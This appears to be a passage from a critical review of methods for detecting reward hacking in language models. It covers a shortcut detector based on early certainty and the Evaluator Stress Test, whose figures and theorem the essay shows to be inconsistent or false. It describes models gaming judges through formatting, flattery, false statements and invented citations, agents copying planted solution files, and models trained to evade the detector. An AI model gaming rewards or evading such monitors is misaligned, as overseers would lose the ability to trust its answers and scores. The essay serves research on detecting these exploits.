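Testing whether a model relied on a hint requires running it again without the hint, and the second answer may differ by chance. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a question in half of its attempts. With one run with the hint and one without, it will be right only with the hint 25 percent of the time, and the definition will count those cases as shortcuts. Several runs of each kind would make this error less likely.

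The definition can also miss a shortcut that the model took but the answer didn't need. A model that copies the hint will count as honest if it could have solved the question anyway. With the biased verifier, a model that always says 20 will count as honest whenever the correct answer is 20.

Zhang and colleagues use this definition to label examples but not as their detector, because a tester can only remove a loophole that somebody has found. Their detector tracks how early the model settles on an answer. They interrupt the reasoning after each step, force the model to begin its final answer, and measure how concentrated its probabilities are on a few possible next tokens. This concentration usually rises gradually when the model works out the answer, but is often high near the start when it takes a shortcut.

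They report F1 scores, which combine *precision* (the share of flagged cases that really are shortcuts) and *recall* (the share of shortcuts that the detector flags). A perfect score is 1. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of three small models they tested, the results were:

| Situation | Early certainty, mathematics | GPT-4o reading the reasoning, mathematics | Early certainty, code | GPT-4o reading the reasoning, code |
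|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hint | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Hidden hint | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Biased verifier | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Early certainty was a good sign of a shortcut in mathematics after the model had trained on the flaw. But when the model saw an open hint in a coding task, checking for early certainty worked no better than reading the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that code is harder because the answers are longer and the method looks only at how an answer begins.

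Nobody has to identify the loophole before running the detector on a new answer. But Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold using examples they had labelled by removing a known hint or loophole. Anyone using the detector on an unfamiliar task would have to assume that the same threshold works there.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Most language model answers can't be checked against a correct verifier. For these, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes changing the answer and observing how its score changes. The specified reward is the score from a judge, another language model that rates answers, and the intended objective is what people prefer.

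Their Evaluator Stress Test makes two kinds of changes to each answer, with five versions of each:

- Format changes turn paragraphs into bullet points, remove headings or alter other markup. The length stays within 5 percent of the original.
- Content changes paraphrase the answer or extract its key information, and keep the format.

For each kind, the test subtracts the average score of the changed versions from the score of the original. If we call the results Δ_format and Δ_content, the test then calculates a ratio:

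- G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number meant to prevent division by zero. A high G should mean that the score depended more on format than on content. The test flags answers with a G above 0.6, a threshold chosen with the help of human labels.

Each changed version must pass an audit in which other models check that it still means the same as the original. One model scores how similar the two texts are, and the score must be above 0.85. Another estimates the probability that each text implies the other, which must be above 0.7. About 94 percent of the format changes and 92 percent of the content changes passed. People checked a sample and judged that about 87 percent of the changes in it kept the meaning.

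These audits take the place of the guarantee that logic provides for the trains. They can establish that two texts have the same meaning, but not that the format doesn't matter. Akter and colleagues point out that a model that adds useful headings may be improving its answers. Readers may also prefer a list to a dense paragraph, as the annotators did in the data that Bharadwaj's team studied, and in that case a judge is right to reward the list.

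### The reported accuracy

Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human judgements during training, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. They report that the combination had a precision of 74.2 percent and a recall of 78.6 percent on 1,200 human-labelled examples, about 17 percent of which were exploits.

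The paper also reports the same two figures for a single task and judge, summarisation with GPT-4. They are the highest of the eight results in their table, so they can't be the average. Other tables give an overall precision of 71.7 percent and recall of 75.2 percent, which is more plausible.

The stress test contributes modestly to the combined F1 score, which fell from 0.734 to 0.694 without it. The score fell to 0.706 without the comparison with human judgements and to 0.714 without the check on reasoning.

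The reported false-positive rate, the share of honest answers that the detectors flagged, was 6.2 percent. That sounds low, but honest answers were much more common than exploits, so about a quarter of all flags were still false alarms. The rate depended heavily on the audits:

| Audit | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 68.2% | 82.1% | 14.8% |
| Standard | 74.2% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
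| Strict | 80.1% | 71.3% | 3.1% |

The rate was 18.3 percent when a format change failed the standard audit. The direction makes sense, because a change that damages the content can lower an honest answer's score.

But the numbers for the loose audit are inconsistent. If 17.1 percent of the examples were exploits, a recall of 82.1 percent and a false-positive rate of 14.8 percent would give a precision of about 53 percent, not 68.2. The numbers would be consistent only if about 28 percent of the examples were exploits. Another table gives the standard false-positive rate as 5.1 percent, with the same precision and recall.

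Two tables also report the same pair of numbers for different measures. One gives F1 scores of 0.734 for the full method and 0.534 for a detector that looks only at length. The other gives 0.734 for the stress test and 0.534 for length alone, but as areas under the ROC curve, which measure the chance that a detector ranks a random exploit above a random honest answer. The numbers could match by coincidence, but more likely one table contains a mistake.

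### What the ratio measures

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1. Their own example of an exploit contradicts this. The answer was repetitive but full of bullet points and headings, and the judge gave it 8.2 out of 10 while people gave it 5.1. Its Δ_format was +0.31 and its Δ_content was −0.12, so:

- G = 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.12) ≈ 1.63

The test can fail because either difference can be negative. Here the paraphrases scored higher than the original. The test still flags the answer, since G is 1.63 and the threshold is 0.6, but that is partly luck. If the paraphrases had scored 0.40 higher instead of 0.12, G would have been about −3.4 and the answer would have passed, even with the same dependence on format.

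The summarisation experiment also has a problem with signs. Format changes such as adding headings raised scores by 0.23 on average, which Akter and colleagues take as evidence that the model was exploiting format. By their definition, however, Δ_format would be −0.23. The result suggests that the judge gives higher scores to answers with headings, but an answer that gains from new headings can't already have been getting the full benefit of them.

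A deeper problem is that the content changes are meant to show how the score responds to quality, but each version has to pass an audit for having the same meaning. A good judge should give a faithful paraphrase the same score as the original, which makes Δ_content close to zero for honest answers. Suppose an honest answer loses 0.02 from reformatting and 0.01 from paraphrasing. Both differences are trivial, but G is about 0.67 and the test flags the answer.

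To measure sensitivity to content, a tester would have to make some versions worse, for instance by adding errors, and check that their scores fall. Looking at the two differences separately would also be safer than dividing one by the other.

### A guarantee that doesn't hold

Akter and colleagues also present a theorem that is supposed to link G to the gap between the judge's score, J, and the human score, H. It says that if G is above a threshold τ, then, provided that the audits classify every change correctly:

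- the average of J − H is at least τ/(1 − τ) × Δ_content − (audit error)

With a threshold of 0.6, the factor τ/(1 − τ) is 1.5. A simple example shows that the theorem is false. Suppose people value an answer and all its changed versions equally, while the judge's scores vary:

| Version | Judge's score (J) | Human score (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| After a format change | 0.5 | 0.8 |
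| After a content change | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Δ_format is 0.2 and Δ_content is 0.1, so G is about 0.67, above the threshold. The human score never changes, so the audit error is zero. The judge underrates the original by 0.1, but the theorem implies that it must overrate the original by at least 0.15. Even with an audit error of 0.15, the largest the paper allows, the theorem would rule out any underrating.

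The mistake is in the last step of the proof. That step correctly splits J − H for the original into the drop in the judge's score after the format change and the gap between the judge and people that remains afterwards. It then leaves out the remaining gap, which would be safe only if that gap couldn't be negative. In the example, the drop is 0.2 and the remaining gap is −0.3, so J − H is −0.1.

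If a format change moves the judge's score by 0.2 but doesn't change the human score, the judge must be wrong by at least 0.1 on at least one of the two versions. But the error may be on the changed version, and the score may be too high or too low. Sensitivity to format is therefore evidence of a flaw in the judge, but some human scores are needed to find out whether the original answer benefited from it.

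### The reinforcement-learning figures

The paper also reports 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall for agents trained by reinforcement learning, on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. It presents these as results of the stress test, and says that for an agent the test would vary things like the physics of a simulator.

But Shihab and colleagues had already reported the same precision and recall, for the same number of episodes, in the July 2025 version of their paper, which describes no test of this kind. Their figures come from six detectors, and the 2026 paper describes the same six:

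- Two compare the specified reward with a known measure of the true objective. They flag an episode if the ratio between them is unusual or their correlation falls.
- Three look for anomalies, such as sudden jumps in the reward, strange sequences of actions, or scores far outside the normal range.
- One checks whether the agent has interfered with the program that calculates the reward.

None of these six detectors changes the environment to see whether the reward persists. Akter and colleagues remove the detectors one at a time to measure how much each part of the reinforcement-learning system contributes, so they don't measure the contribution of a perturbation test.

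Three famous cases used as a further check also provide no evidence that changing the physics would have caught the exploits. One detector flagged the circling boat in CoastRunners by comparing the targets it hit with its progress in the race. Another flagged the Tetris program because it paused the game so often. A third found four of five exploits in the hide-and-seek game by looking for impossible positions and speeds. These may be good ways to catch exploits, especially when the true objective is easy to measure, but they don't test the effect of changing the physics.

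### Exploits that survive the changes

The most useful experiment in the paper measures what the stress test misses. An exploit that keeps earning reward under every change the tester makes is a *stable exploit*, and an invariance test can't catch it. Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples of each of three kinds that don't depend on format, and had three people verify them. They then compared the recall of the stress test with that of the detector that tracks agreement between the judge and people:

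| Kind of exploit | Stress test | Tracking human judgements | All detectors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Changing a false statement's format doesn't make it true, and a judge that misses the error in one format will probably miss it in another. The low recall is therefore predictable from the test's design. A tester could catch some of these exploits with a different change. For example, replacing an invented citation with a real, relevant one should raise the score if the judge checks sources and leave it unchanged otherwise, but the tester would have to suspect the citations before trying this.

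The exact percentages are doubtful. With 150 examples of each kind, none of the nine figures for stable exploits corresponds to a whole number of examples. For example, 21 out of 150 is 14.0 percent and 22 is 14.7 percent, so no count gives 14.2. The figures may be averages over several runs. The two detectors differ so much that small errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

Tracking agreement with human judgements works because it adds a second scorer. In the summarisation experiment, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human judgements fell from 0.84 at the first training checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth checkpoint. Tracking this agreement requires ongoing human judgements, and Akter and colleagues collected human preferences at all ten checkpoints in their experiments, although they say that their system needs no additional human labels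 after an initial calibration.

This detector would still miss any bias that the judge and the people share, such as a taste for flattery.

Models can also learn to evade the stress test. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models that had a description of the detector and instructions to keep exploiting the judge, the detector's precision fell to 65.9 percent and its recall to 68.7 percent, and its false-positive rate rose to 12.3 percent. The combined F1 score fell only from 0.734 to 0.709 when they tried three kinds of changes they hadn't used in development, such as reordering sentences and shifting between formal and casual language. The detector therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the particular changes, as long as they are changes of style.

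### Planting the loophole

To measure what an invariance test misses, researchers need examples in which they know whether the model used an exploit. The planted flaws in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* provide such examples without human labels. One flaw is a hidden file containing the solution, and the program records whether the agent opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar design to command-line tasks.

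The record shows that an agent used the loophole, while removing the loophole shows whether the agent needed it. An agent that opens the file but then solves the game by itself would appear in the record, yet pass a test with the file removed. An agent that copies the solution from the file would also pass that test if it found another copy. The record would still show the copying if the program monitors both files.

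Researchers could therefore plant several loopholes, run an invariance test on the agents, and count how many of the recorded exploits it catches. The resulting recall figure wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. It would apply only to loopholes the researchers thought of, and the test may well do worse on others.
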